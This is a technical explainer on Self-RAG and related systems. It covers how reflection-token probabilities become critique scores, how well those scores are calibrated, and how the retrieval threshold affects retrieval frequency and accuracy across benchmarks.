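# Controlling retrieval-augmented generation at decoding time with reflection-token probabilities

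## Retrieval-augmented generation and reflection tokens

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for building language models that look things up and rate their own sentences as they write. It adds a small set of special tokens, called reflection tokens, to the model's vocabulary. Each one records a judgement: whether to fetch a passage, whether the passage is relevant to the question, whether the passage supports the sentence just written, or whether the answer is useful. These judgements are part of the model's ordinary output, so each has a probability. While the model runs, a user can use these probabilities to change how often it looks things up, or to favour well-supported sentences over fluent ones, without retraining it.

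### How a model picks its next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 of them in Llama 2, the open model behind Self-RAG). Given the text so far, the model computes one number z for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

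Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and only three tokens matter: "Paris" with z = 5, "Lyon" with z = 2 and "a" with z = 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

The model only outputs a probability for each possible next token. A separate procedure, the decoding method, chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It is simple and repeatable, but it discards the probabilities, so a token chosen with probability 0.51 looks the same in the text as one chosen with probability 0.99. Most of the controls in Self-RAG keep and use these probabilities for a handful of tokens.

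### What retrieval adds, and where it fails

A plain language model answers from what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation also gives it passages from an outside collection, often Wikipedia cut into pieces of about 100 words. A search component, the retriever, finds the passages that best match the question, and the program adds them to the prompt. The model's weights stay the same, but the probability of an answer y is now conditioned on both the question x and a passage d, instead of on x alone.

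*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) divides methods for improving a trained model into those that work on its input, mainly retrieval, and those that work on its output, such as searching over several possible continuations. Self-RAG does both, and Asai and colleagues designed it to address a problem with each.

Ordinary retrieval-augmented systems fetch a fixed number of passages for every request, whether or not they help. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced *PopQA*, a set of questions mostly about obscure people and things, and compared GPT-3's answers with and without one retrieved passage. Retrieval turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of the questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. GPT-3 was right both ways on 24%, so its accuracy was 34% without retrieval and 41% with it. Always picking the better of the two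 answers would have raised accuracy to 51%, so retrieving for every question achieved less than half of the possible gain. The harmful cases were mostly failures of search. The retrieved passage contained the correct answer in only 14% of them, compared with 88% of the cases where retrieval helped.

GPT-3 is an old model, but better search has not removed the problem. *LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label the top ten passages for about 5,000 questions from five datasets. Between 20% and 35% of the passages were misleading, meaning on topic but liable to produce a wrong answer. The stronger retrieval systems were at the upper end of that range, presumably because a passage that closely resembles an answer is also more convincing when it is wrong.

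Even when retrieval returns a good passage, a model can write something the passage does not support. Ordinary training does not teach it to stay with the evidence. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) found that when ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered open-ended questions with citations, about half the answers lacked full support from the passages they cited.

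In the same work, Gao and colleagues tested a possible remedy on a different dataset. They sampled four ChatGPT answers per question and kept the one whose citations best supported it, as judged by a separate 11-billion-parameter model. The share of supported sentences rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, while correctness barely changed (40.4 to 40.2). Part of that rise comes from using the same model to pick and score the answers, but human raters also found the citations better. Self-RAG also chooses among drafts by how well the evidence supports them, but it uses the writing model itself as the checker.

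### The four reflection tokens

Each reflection token represents the answer to one question, based on particular pieces of text, and takes one of a few values. In the table, x is the user's request, d is a retrieved passage, and y is the text the model has written.

| Token | Question | Looks at | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Should the program fetch passages now? | x, and y so far if there is any | yes, no, continue |
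| IsRel | Does the passage help with the request? | x, d | relevant, irrelevant |
| IsSup | Does the passage support what the model wrote? | x, d, y | fully supported, partially supported, no support |
| IsUse | Is this a useful response? | x, y | 5 (best) down to 1 |

IsRel, IsSup and IsUse are the critique tokens. Retrieve, IsRel and IsSup apply to each segment, while IsUse rates the whole answer. Asai and colleagues used one sentence per segment in their experiments.

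Some of the names don't make the definitions clear. "Continue" means the program keeps using the passage it has already fetched. "No support" covers both sentences that the passage never mentions and sentences that it contradicts. IsUse deliberately ignores truth, so a false answer that looks helpful can score 5, while a true statement that misses the question scores low. One of the worked examples used for labeling gives a 2 to an accurate sentence about Boris Johnson's years in office, because the question was who held the post in 2023.

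The code that Asai and colleagues released comes with a short example. Asked for the difference between llamas and alpacas, the model writes "Sure!" and then emits Retrieve = yes. Given an encyclopaedia paragraph about alpacas, it produces this (with the token names spelled out and the sentence cut short):

> IsRel = relevant → "Alpacas are considerably smaller than llamas …" → IsSup = fully supported → IsUse = 5

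The sentence labelled fully supported copies the last sentence in the paragraph word for word. That fits the labelling rule, which reserved "fully supported" for text almost identical to part of the evidence, and it suggests that preferring high support will often favor close copying. When asked to find the odd one out among Twitter, Instagram and WhatsApp, the model emits Retrieve = no and later IsUse = 5. It never emits IsRel or IsSup, since there is no passage to judge.

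### Training

Asai and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to label between roughly 4,000 and 19,000 examples for each kind of reflection token, then trained a smaller model, the critic, to reproduce the labels. The critic started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Together with a retriever, it added reflection tokens and passages to a collection of about 150,000 requests and answers (145,619 according to the appendix). All of this happened offline, before the final model, the generator, was trained. The generator is a Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters and a vocabulary enlarged by the reflection tokens. It was trained on the annotated collection by next-token prediction, with the retrieved passages excluded from the loss so that it would learn to use passages rather than write them. The critic is not used when the generator runs.

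### Why the judgements can be adjusted afterwards

A reflection token is an ordinary vocabulary item, so the model assigns it a probability wherever it could appear. For example, after one candidate sentence the model might assign 0.90 to "fully supported", 0.08 to "partially supported" and 0.02 to "no support", and after another, 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10. Greedy decoding outputs "fully supported" both times. A program that reads the probabilities can rank the first sentence higher, because "fully supported" is only slightly more likely than "partially supported" after the second.

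The program can also use token probabilities to decide when to search, fetching passages whenever the probability of Retrieve = yes exceeds a threshold set by the user, even if "no" is the more likely token. It can also weight the critique scores before adding them, so that support counts for more in one application and usefulness in another. Asai and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of fitting a model to people's preferences, where changing the balance between two aims often means retraining the model.

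Controlling generation with reflection tokens requires a model that has learned the tokens and a program with access to their probabilities. The first condition rules out many commercial models. In *RAGLAB*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) rebuilt six retrieval methods in a common framework and trained new Self-RAG models on Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They left Self-RAG out of their comparison on GPT-3.5 because closed models do not let outsiders add special tokens during training. The second condition is easy to meet with downloaded weights but much harder to meet through a service that returns only text.

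*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still covers the four reflection tokens, alongside corrective RAG, in which a separate evaluator grades the passages. This evaluator can work with a generator that was not trained on reflection tokens, but it is one more model to run.

### Datasets and measures

Most of the evidence about these controls comes from six tasks.

| Task | What the model must do | Main measure |
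|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Answer short factual questions, such as a person's occupation | Match accuracy |
| TriviaQA | Answer general trivia questions | Match accuracy |
| PubHealth | Say whether a statement about public health is true | Accuracy |
| ARC-Challenge | Choose the right option in a school science question | Accuracy |
| ASQA | Write a long answer to an ambiguous question, with citations | Correctness, citation precision and recall, MAUVE |
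| Biographies | Write a short life of a named person | FactScore |

PopQA has about 14,000 questions, generated from the Wikidata knowledge base using templates. Asai and colleagues used only the 1,399 about the rarest subjects, those with fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month. A model's memory is weakest on these subjects, so retrieval can help most with them, and the PopQA results provide little evidence about performance on familiar subjects.

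*ASQA* (2022) collected long answers to 6,316 questions that have more than one correct reply. *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering* (2022) quotes the example "Who directed Scarface?", which has two answers because Howard Hawks directed the 1932 film and Brian de Palma the 1983 one. A good answer covers both, and the correctness score is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text. Self-RAG's training collection included 3,897 ASQA examples, so the dataset was not wholly new to the model.

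*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines FactScore as the percentage of claims in a text that are factual. It does not penalise omissions, so a short, cautious biography can score higher than a fuller one. Asai and colleagues similarly say their 7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat the larger one on factual precision because it tended to write shorter, closely grounded text.

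For short answers, the choice of measure can decide who wins. Match accuracy counts an answer as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. F1 compares the words of the two texts. With P the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that the model produced,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer is "Brian de Palma". A model that writes only those three words scores 1 on both match accuracy and F1. A model that writes "Scarface, released in 1983, was directed by Brian de Palma" still scores 1 on match accuracy, but its F1 drops to 0.46 because P is 3/10 and R is 1. Match accuracy has the opposite weakness of being too lenient, since it would also count "either Howard Hawks or Brian de Palma" as correct.

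Self-RAG tends to answer in full sentences, so the choice between F1 and match accuracy matters a good deal. On questions from outside Self-RAG's training data, Hsu and colleagues found that its answers averaged 11.9 words, against 4.2 for an ordinary Llama 3.1 model. Their own system scored well above Self-RAG on F1 (0.534 against 0.364), even after they had trimmed Self-RAG's answers, but the two did not differ significantly on match accuracy. In the reproduction by Zhang and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Self-RAG model, retrieving every time, scored higher than plain retrieval on PopQA in accuracy (45.2% against 39.6%) but lower in F1 (16.8 against 39.0). A reported gain in one measure therefore need not carry over to the other.

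The citation measures come from Gao and colleagues, who use a model trained to detect whether one text implies another. Citation recall is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and follow from their cited passages taken together. Citation precision is a score for each citation. A citation counts as good if the cited passages together fully support its sentence and the citation is not superfluous. A citation is superfluous if its passage cannot support the sentence alone and the remaining citations support the sentence just as well without it.

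MAUVE estimates how closely a body of machine-written text resembles human writing, and researchers use it to measure fluency. Gao and colleagues treat it mainly as a sanity check because it is also sensitive to length and style. A setting may therefore lower MAUVE by shortening the answers rather than by making the prose worse.

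## How token probabilities become critique scores, and how accurate they are

To compare candidates, the program must turn each critique token's probabilities into a single number, the critique score. Asai and colleagues calculate these scores with three fixed formulas in the appendix to their paper.

### The three formulas

The relevance score is the probability of "relevant" as a share of the probability of both values:

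s_rel = p(relevant) / (p(relevant) + p(irrelevant))

The support score gives full credit for "fully supported", half credit for "partially supported" and nothing for "no support":

s_sup = (p(fully) + 0.5 × p(partially)) / (p(fully) + p(partially) + p(none))

The usefulness score gives grades 1 to 5 the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and averages them:

s_use = (−1 × p(1) − 0.5 × p(2) + 0 × p(3) + 0.5 × p(4) + 1 × p(5)) / (p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + p(4) + p(5))

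Suppose the model gives a sentence probabilities of 0.50 for full support, 0.40 for partial support and 0.10 for none. The support score is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70. If it also gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to usefulness grades 5, 4 and 3, the usefulness score is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.75. The usefulness score is always (average grade − 3) / 2, and the average grade here is 4.5.

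Relevance and support scores run from 0 to 1, and usefulness scores from −1 to 1. Only the relevance score has the form of a probability. A support score of 0.70 is an average amount of credit, not a 70% chance that the passage supports the sentence.

The main text of the same paper defines the scores more simply, as the normalised probability of the best value alone. The example would then score 0.50 for support and 0.60 for usefulness. The choice of definition can reverse a ranking. A second sentence with support probabilities of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40 would beat the first by 0.55 to 0.50 on the simple definition, but lose by 0.575 to 0.70 on the appendix's formula, because the model assigns a 40% probability to "no support". The appendix presents its formulas as the details of the search calculation, so they are the better guide for anyone rebuilding the method.

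Averaging can also give the same score to sentences with different risks of being unsupported. A sentence that is certain to be partially supported scores 0.5, and so does one with equal chances of full support and no support. A user who mainly wants to avoid unsupported sentences would prefer the first.

### What normalising discards

Where a support token could appear, the model might assign a probability of 0.30 to "fully supported", 0.24 to "partially supported", 0.06 to "no support" and 0.40 to the rest of the vocabulary. Dividing the first three by their sum, 0.60, gives the 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 of the example above. Probabilities of 0.0050, 0.0040 and 0.0010, with 0.99 on other tokens, would give the same result, because normalising keeps the ratios between the three values but discards how likely the model was to produce any of the three tokens at that point.

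The softmax formula explains why. Its denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels, and the relevance score depends only on the gap between two of the model's raw numbers:

s_rel = 1 / (1 + exp(z_irrelevant − z_relevant))

If z is 2 higher for "relevant" than for "irrelevant", the score is 0.88, whatever the model computes for the other 32,000 tokens.

This is usually what a user wants, since the chance that the next token is an ordinary word has little to do with whether the passage supports the sentence. But a very small total may mean that the program is reading the probabilities at the wrong position, or that the model would not normally produce a reflection token there. A program can store the total alongside the score with no extra computation.

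### Good rankings and honest probabilities

A score ranks well if better candidates tend to get higher numbers, and it is calibrated if those numbers match observed frequencies. Suppose answers scoring 0.95 are right 60% of the time and answers scoring 0.85 are right 30% of the time. The score is useful for choosing between two answers, but it is far too high to be read as the probability that either is right.

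Self-RAG multiplies each critique score by a weight and adds the results to the candidate's own probability, so the distances between scores matter as well as their order. If support scores all fall between 0.90 and 0.99 while relevance scores range from 0.20 to 0.90, relevance will decide most comparisons even if the weights are equal. A fixed cut-off, such as discarding every sentence with a support score below 0.5, also needs a given score to mean the same thing for every question.

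Next-token training pushes probabilities towards the frequencies of the critic's labels in the training data. At best, a probability of 0.9 for "fully supported" means that the critic would have given that label in 90% of similar training cases. The way Asai and colleagues built the training data probably also raises the scores. For each sentence that needed evidence, their program retrieved several passages and kept one that was relevant and gave at least partial support, picking at random only if none qualified. Favourable labels are therefore more common in the training data than among the passages a search returns, all of which the finished model has to judge.

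Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how well Self-RAG's usefulness score works as a measure of confidence. One language model writes guidance from a retrieved passage, a second model, acting as the user, answers the question with that guidance, and GPT-4o-mini marks the answer. They compared Self-RAG with their own system, CalibRAG, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. CalibRAG trains a separate function to predict, from the query and the passage, how likely the simulated user is to answer correctly. Each training label is the share of correct answers among ten samples, so the function learns from results rather than from another model's rating of the text.

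They used three measures besides accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

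The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

| Dataset | System | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Self-RAG | 36.2% | 0.484 | 0.522 | 0.545 |
| Natural Questions | CalibRAG | 37.4% | 0.635 | 0.258 | 0.287 |
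| WebQA | Self-RAG | 39.7% | 0.519 | 0.478 | 0.503 |
| WebQA | CalibRAG | 40.5% | 0.688 | 0.217 | 0.262 |

The two systems were about equally accurate, but Self-RAG's usefulness score did not separate right answers from wrong ones and was far too high. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence on Natural Questions was about 0.88 (0.362 + 0.522), for answers that were right 36% of the time. CalibRAG did much better but was still not well calibrated in this test. Giving every question the same confidence, equal to a system's overall accuracy, would have produced a Brier score of 0.23 or 0.24 on each dataset, better than either system's score.

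This is strong evidence against showing users the usefulness score as confidence, but weaker evidence about Self-RAG's search. IsUse is defined without regard to truth, so there is no reason to expect it to predict correctness, and Jang and colleagues did not test the relevance or support scores this way. AUROC also compares answers to different questions, while the search compares candidates for the same question.

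Another system in their experiments uses a score more like the relevance score. It is a model fine-tuned to judge whether a proposed answer is true, and its confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". With Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the retriever, but an ECE of 0.25 to 0.28. So a normalised token probability can rank answers fairly well even when it differs from their actual accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average. On yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, the score's ECE rose to 0.52.

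### How closely the labels agree

Self-RAG's generator learned to make its judgements from the critic, which learned from GPT-4. Asai and colleagues checked GPT-4 by comparing 20 of its labels of each type with their own judgements. They tested the critic on GPT-4 labels held out from its training.

| Token | GPT-4 agrees with the researchers | Critic agrees with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 95% | 93.8% |
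| IsSup | 90% | 93.5% |
| IsRel | 95% | 80.2% |
| IsUse | 80% | 73.5% |

Errors can accumulate along this chain. If the two sets of errors are independent, the critic's support labels would match the researchers' judgements about 84% of the time (0.90 × 0.935), and its relevance labels about 77% of the time. These estimates are rough because 20 examples is a small sample. Agreement on 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 70% and 97%.

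Accuracy on relevance is surprisingly low, since the token has only two values and guessing would give 50% on a balanced set. A smaller critic, the 3-billion-parameter FLAN model, did slightly better on relevance (82.0%) and much worse on support (73.1%). This suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the labels, because whether a passage "provides useful information" is more a matter of opinion than whether it states a particular fact.

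The exact-agreement figure for usefulness probably makes the critic look worse than it is, because it counts a 4 in place of a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 in place of a 5. The first mistake shifts the usefulness score by 0.5, while the second shifts it by 2. Both critics mostly confused grades 4 and 5, and the researchers also disagreed with GPT-4 mainly over neighbouring grades.

A critic can agree closely with GPT-4 and still be wrong. If GPT-4 regularly misreads a certain kind of passage, a critic that learns the same misreading is scored as correct. A support label also describes only how a sentence relates to a passage, so a false sentence can correctly be labelled "fully supported" when the passage is wrong.

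### Mistakes in the finished model

The most direct check of the generator's own tokens is a small human evaluation. Asai and colleagues sampled 50 outputs from PopQA and the biography task and asked annotators whether they agreed with the relevance and support tokens. The annotators agreed with most of them. They also rated whether answers were plausible and supported by the evidence, and PopQA answers scored higher than biographies. This second rating excluded answers that Self-RAG had marked as irrelevant or unsupported, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model rejects good answers.

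One PopQA question was "Who is the author of The Lie?" The retrieved passage was about *Lying*, a 2011 essay by Sam Harris. Self-RAG marked the passage as relevant, named Sam Harris as the author, marked that sentence as fully supported, and gave the answer a usefulness grade of 5. The annotators rated the answer plausible but unsupported and marked both the relevance and support tokens as incorrect.

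A single confusion between two titles produced all three favourable judgements. The critique scores come from one model reading the same text, so they can all be wrong together, and their sum is not three independent checks. Self-RAG also stays unusually close to its passages. Among the TriviaQA and PopQA questions it answered correctly, only 2% of answers were missing from the retrieved text, compared with 15% to 20% for three other models. This helps prevent made-up answers, but it makes wrongly accepting a passage more harmful.

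A different problem occurs in a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, where two unsupported sentences have no support token. The first sentence matched the passage, and Self-RAG correctly marked it as fully supported. The model then emitted "continue" before each of the next two sentences, which state that Bodrov was born in Moscow and that he is president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers. The passage mentions neither fact. The annotators still counted the relevance and support tokens as correct, because the only support token applied to the first sentence. Token accuracy can therefore be high even when the output contains unsupported claims that have no support token.

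The judgements can also catch the model's own errors. In a biography of the banker Rory Tapner, Self-RAG wrote that he had been chief executive of Coutts since 2010, although according to the retrieved passage he stepped down in 2015. It then generated a critique token marking the sentence as contradicted by the passage.

### Relevance judgements in a model that reads images

In *mR2AG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to questions about pictures, such as when a pictured aircraft first flew. They fine-tuned LLaVA, an open model that takes images and text, to emit one token for whether to retrieve and another for whether a paragraph is relevant. It has no tokens for support or usefulness. When the model emits the token to retrieve, the program fetches five Wikipedia articles and splits them into paragraphs. The model judges each paragraph separately and answers only from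 those it marks as relevant.

The retrieval token was right on 99.2% to 99.8% of questions from InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, two collections that call for outside knowledge, and on 96.7% to 100% of questions from four general image benchmarks, where the right choice was not to retrieve. These figures overstate how well the token identifies questions that need retrieval. The researchers counted every question in a knowledge collection as needing retrieval and every question in a general benchmark as not needing it. They had labelled the training data the same way, so a model could score well by recognising the style of a dataset. Some of the knowledge questions also did not need a search, since a version of LLaVA fine-tuned to answer without one scored 21.9% on InfoSeek's validation set.

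The relevance token matched GPT-4's labels 91.7% of the time on InfoSeek, and was correct 93.9% and 94.9% of the time on two types of question in Encyclopedic-VQA. The Encyclopedic-VQA figures are a better measure of accuracy because that dataset records which paragraphs contain the evidence. But relevant paragraphs are rare, so high accuracy can be misleading. The InfoSeek runs had about 39 paragraphs per question. If two of them held the evidence, a model that marked every paragraph as irrelevant would be right 95% of the time. A model that wrongly accepted 8% of the other 37 would let in about three irrelevant paragraphs, more than the two relevant ones.

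The order of the accepted paragraphs therefore matters, and here the token's probability proved useful. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a final answer from the candidates that had passed the relevance test:

| How the program chose the answer | InfoSeek validation score |
|---|---|
| At random | 32.7 |
| Probability of the answer's own words | 36.7 |
| Similarity between the image and the Wikipedia entry | 37.5 |
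| Probability of "relevant" | 39.2 |
| Product of all three | 40.2 |

Every candidate already had the label "relevant", so the 6.5-point gain over random choice came entirely from using that label's probability. This supports ranking candidates by a token's probability, at least for relevance, even if the probability isn't calibrated. The other two signals together added only one point.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

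Even when scores have no overall bias, the highest one tends to be too high, because a candidate can rank first through a scoring error as well as through its quality. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that at least one has a large error in its favour.

Suppose one candidate has a true support of 0.70 and the other four have 0.60. Each score equals the true value plus an error of −0.2, 0 or +0.2. The three errors are equally likely and independent across candidates, so each score is correct on average. The best candidate will score 0.50, 0.70 or 0.90, and each of the others will score 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80.

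- At 0.90 the best candidate always wins.
- At 0.70 it wins only if none of the four rivals scores 0.80, which has a probability of (2/3)^4 = 0.198.
- At 0.50 it wins only if all four rivals score 0.40, which has a probability of (1/3)^4 = 0.012.

Its overall chance of winning is (1 + 0.198 + 0.012) / 3, or 40%. In the other 60% of cases the program picks a worse sentence that happened to get a better score. The same calculation for different numbers of candidates (K), with one good candidate each time, gives:

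| K | Chance of picking the best | Average winning score | Average true support of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 34% | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Choosing by score still beats choosing at random, which would find the best of five candidates only 20% of the time. But as the number of candidates grows, the winning score rises while the winner's true support falls, and with ten candidates the score is 0.20 too high. This example leaves out the possibility that a longer list contains better passages. Self-RAG chooses among five retrieved passages by default, and among ten for biographies and open-domain questions.

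If the model overrates every candidate by 0.2, the scores are badly calibrated but the ranking stays the same. Only errors that differ between candidates can change which one is chosen. The passage about *Lying* is a likely example, because a passage clearly about something else would have scored low, leaving this near match with the highest score.

Anyone who wants to read a winning score as a probability should therefore check how accurate the scores of past winners were. Checking randomly chosen candidates instead would make winning scores look more reliable than they are, because the search tends to pick candidates whose scores are too high.

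## The threshold that decides when to retrieve

The program has to decide whether to fetch passages before it has any candidates to score, so it relies on the Retrieve token alone. In the rule that Asai and colleagues give in their appendix, the program retrieves when

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ

The user sets δ, the retrieval threshold, to a number between 0 and 1. A lower δ means more retrieval.

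Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" a probability of 0.7. A program that follows the most probable token does not retrieve. A program that retrieves whenever the probability of "yes" is above δ does so with δ = 0.2, but not with δ = 0.5.

Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. At δ = 0.2 the program retrieves as long as "no" is less than four times as likely as "yes". At δ = 0.75 it retrieves only if "yes" is more than three times as likely as "no". In terms of the model's raw numbers z, the condition is

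z_yes − z_no > ln(δ / (1 − δ))

Lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.2 has the same effect as adding 1.39 to the logit for "yes" and then choosing whichever of "yes" and "no" has the larger logit.

### Two complications

A threshold of 0.5 can trigger retrieval when greedy decoding would not, because greedy decoding considers the whole vocabulary while the threshold rule compares only "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.03, "no" has 0.02 and the word "The" has 0.60, greedy decoding writes "The" and continues without retrieving. The threshold rule computes 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.6 and retrieves. This situation does arise in practice. In the examples that Asai and colleagues released with their code, the model writes "Sure!" before one Retrieve token and a full sentence about social media platforms before another.

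The other complication is the value "continue", which keeps the current passage in use. The appendix formula leaves it out, while the main text normalises over all the values of Retrieve. Suppose the probabilities are 0.15 for "yes", 0.15 for "no" and 0.70 for "continue". The appendix formula gives 0.5 and the main-text formula gives 0.15, so at δ = 0.2 only the appendix formula triggers a new search, even though "continue" is by far the most probable value. This affects only long answers, because a short answer has no earlier passage to continue with.

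### What the published settings imply

Asai and colleagues set δ to 0.2 for most tasks, "to encourage frequent retrieval", and to 0 for ASQA. Softmax never produces a probability of zero, so δ = 0 means the model always retrieves. The released command for ASQA gets the same result by switching to the always-retrieve mode, which bypasses the threshold. They chose this setting because ASQA answers need citations, and a sentence written without a passage has nothing to cite. It is therefore not evidence that the model's retrieval decisions are poor.

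The value of 0.2 is more informative. Let r be the probability that a question needs retrieval, b the benefit of retrieving when it does, and c the cost of retrieving when it doesn't. Retrieving is worthwhile on average when r × b > (1 − r) × c, which rearranges to

r > c / (b + c)

If the normalised probability of "yes" were a calibrated estimate of r, the right threshold would be c / (b + c). A threshold of 0.2 would then suit someone who gains four times as much from a needed retrieval as they lose from a needless one. Alternatively, the threshold may compensate for the model's probabilities for "yes" being too low. Both explanations fit the stated aim of encouraging retrieval. When the ratio falls between 0.2 and 0.5, the program retrieves even though the model assigns a higher probability to "no" than to "yes". Asai and colleagues also ran an ablation in which the emitted token, rather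 than the threshold, determines whether the program retrieves.

The probabilities may be a poor estimate of r. GPT-4 produced the original labels by judging whether outside documents would help to write a better response, without considering what Llama 2 already knows. A question about the capital of France calls for a fact, so it could reasonably get the label "yes", although almost any language model can answer it from memory. Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Open-RAG* that models differ in what they know, so one model's labels may be a poor guide to when another needs retrieval.

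Next-token training also fits the probability of "yes" to the mix of training examples. About 63% of them came from general instruction-following collections, which include requests for poems and advice, and the rest came from collections that call for outside knowledge. "Yes" is the right label far more often on a benchmark made up entirely of factual questions, so a model that does not fully adjust to the difference will give it too little probability.

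Longer answers are more likely to trigger retrieval because the program applies the threshold before every segment. If each segment independently has a 30% chance of passing, a six-segment answer has an 88% chance of at least one retrieval (1 − 0.7^6). The same δ can therefore trigger retrieval only occasionally on short questions but at least once in nearly every biography.

### The original sweep

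Asai and colleagues varied the threshold δ on PubHealth and PopQA and measured how often the 7-billion-parameter model retrieved and how accurate it was. Retrieval frequency changed sharply on both datasets. As the model retrieved less often, its accuracy fell only a little on PubHealth and considerably more on PopQA. They plotted normalised accuracy, so these losses are relative and not in percentage points.

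Their main results help to explain the difference. They tested several ordinary models on the same datasets, once without passages and once with passages for every question:

| Model | PopQA, without → with | PubHealth, without → with | TriviaQA, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 23.6 → 46.7 | 49.8 → 40.2 | 54.5 → 64.1 |
| Alpaca 13B | 24.4 → 46.1 | 55.5 → 51.1 | 61.3 → 66.9 |
| ChatGPT | 29.3 → 50.8 | 70.1 → 54.7 | 74.3 → 65.7 |

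On PopQA, retrieval added more than 20 points for every model, so any threshold that prevents retrieval there greatly reduces accuracy. On PubHealth, retrieval lowered the accuracy of all three. Self-RAG still benefited slightly from retrieval on PubHealth, probably because, unlike these models, it learned to work with passages during training.

Whether retrieval helps depends on the model as well as the dataset. On TriviaQA, retrieval raised Alpaca 7B's score by 9.6 points but lowered ChatGPT's by 8.6. ChatGPT already knew more of the answers, so passages could help it less often and misleading ones could do more harm. A threshold that suits a weak model could therefore make a stronger model perform worse.

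The sweep shows that δ changes how often the program retrieves, but not whether it retrieves for the right questions. PopQA is particularly unsuited to testing the latter, because its subjects are so obscure that retrieving every time is close to the best policy.

### RetrievalQA

In *RetrievalQA*, Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024) built a dataset to test retrieval decisions directly. They began with 9,336 questions from five sources: news quizzes from October 2023 to January 2024, questions whose answers change quickly, questions about invented personal diaries, the rare-subject part of PopQA, and TriviaQA. They asked GPT-4 to answer them from memory and kept only the questions where its answer shared no words with the reference answer. They reasoned that weaker models were unlikely to answer a question from memory if GPT-4 could not. The correct decision for all 1,271 remaining questions is to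 retrieve.

Three quarters of these questions (954) come from PopQA and TriviaQA, which Asai and colleagues had also used, so most are of a kind Self-RAG had done well on. Zhang and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter model with five passages per question. They tested three thresholds and also ran the model once with no threshold, leaving it to emit the Retrieve token itself.

| Setting | Retrieved | Match accuracy |
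|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.25 | 100.0% | 31.9% |
| δ = 0.5 | 23.0% | 10.6% |
| δ = 0.75 | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Model emits the token itself | 0.4% | 6.0% |

Without a threshold, the model triggered retrieval on about five of the 1,271 questions. This is the clearest evidence that the low published threshold was necessary. Setting δ = 0.5 triggered retrieval for 23.0% of questions, so even that threshold gives very different results from following the model's own output. The likely reason, as explained above, is that an ordinary word, rather than "yes" or "no", is usually the most probable token at the start of these answers.

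Accuracy closely follows the amount of retrieval because every question in this test needs it. Retrieving for all the questions raised accuracy from 6.0% to 31.9%, a gain of 25.9 points. At δ = 0.5, the model retrieved for 23.0% of the questions and reached 10.6%. Retrieving for a random 23.0% would be expected to give 6.0 + 0.23 × 25.9 = 12.0%, so the questions the model picked benefited slightly less from retrieval than the average question.

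### Adding questions the model can answer

A test in which every question needs retrieval favors methods that retrieve more. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues addressed this by adding 1,514 questions that the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 could answer from memory. They assumed that larger models would also know the answers. Self-RAG answered 88.2% correctly without retrieval, so the assumption mostly holds.

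The table below covers all 2,785 questions. A decision counts as correct if the program retrieves for a difficult question (1,271 in total) or does not retrieve for an easy one (1,514 in total). The column for easy questions was calculated from the other published figures.

| Setting | Retrieved, difficult questions | Retrieved, easy questions | Correct decisions | Match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
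| δ = 0.25 | 100.0% | 100% | 45.6% | 64.3% |
| δ = 0.5 | 23.0% | about 21% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| δ = 0.75 | 0.0% | 0% | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| Model emits the token itself | 0.4% | about 0% | 54.5% | 49.3% |

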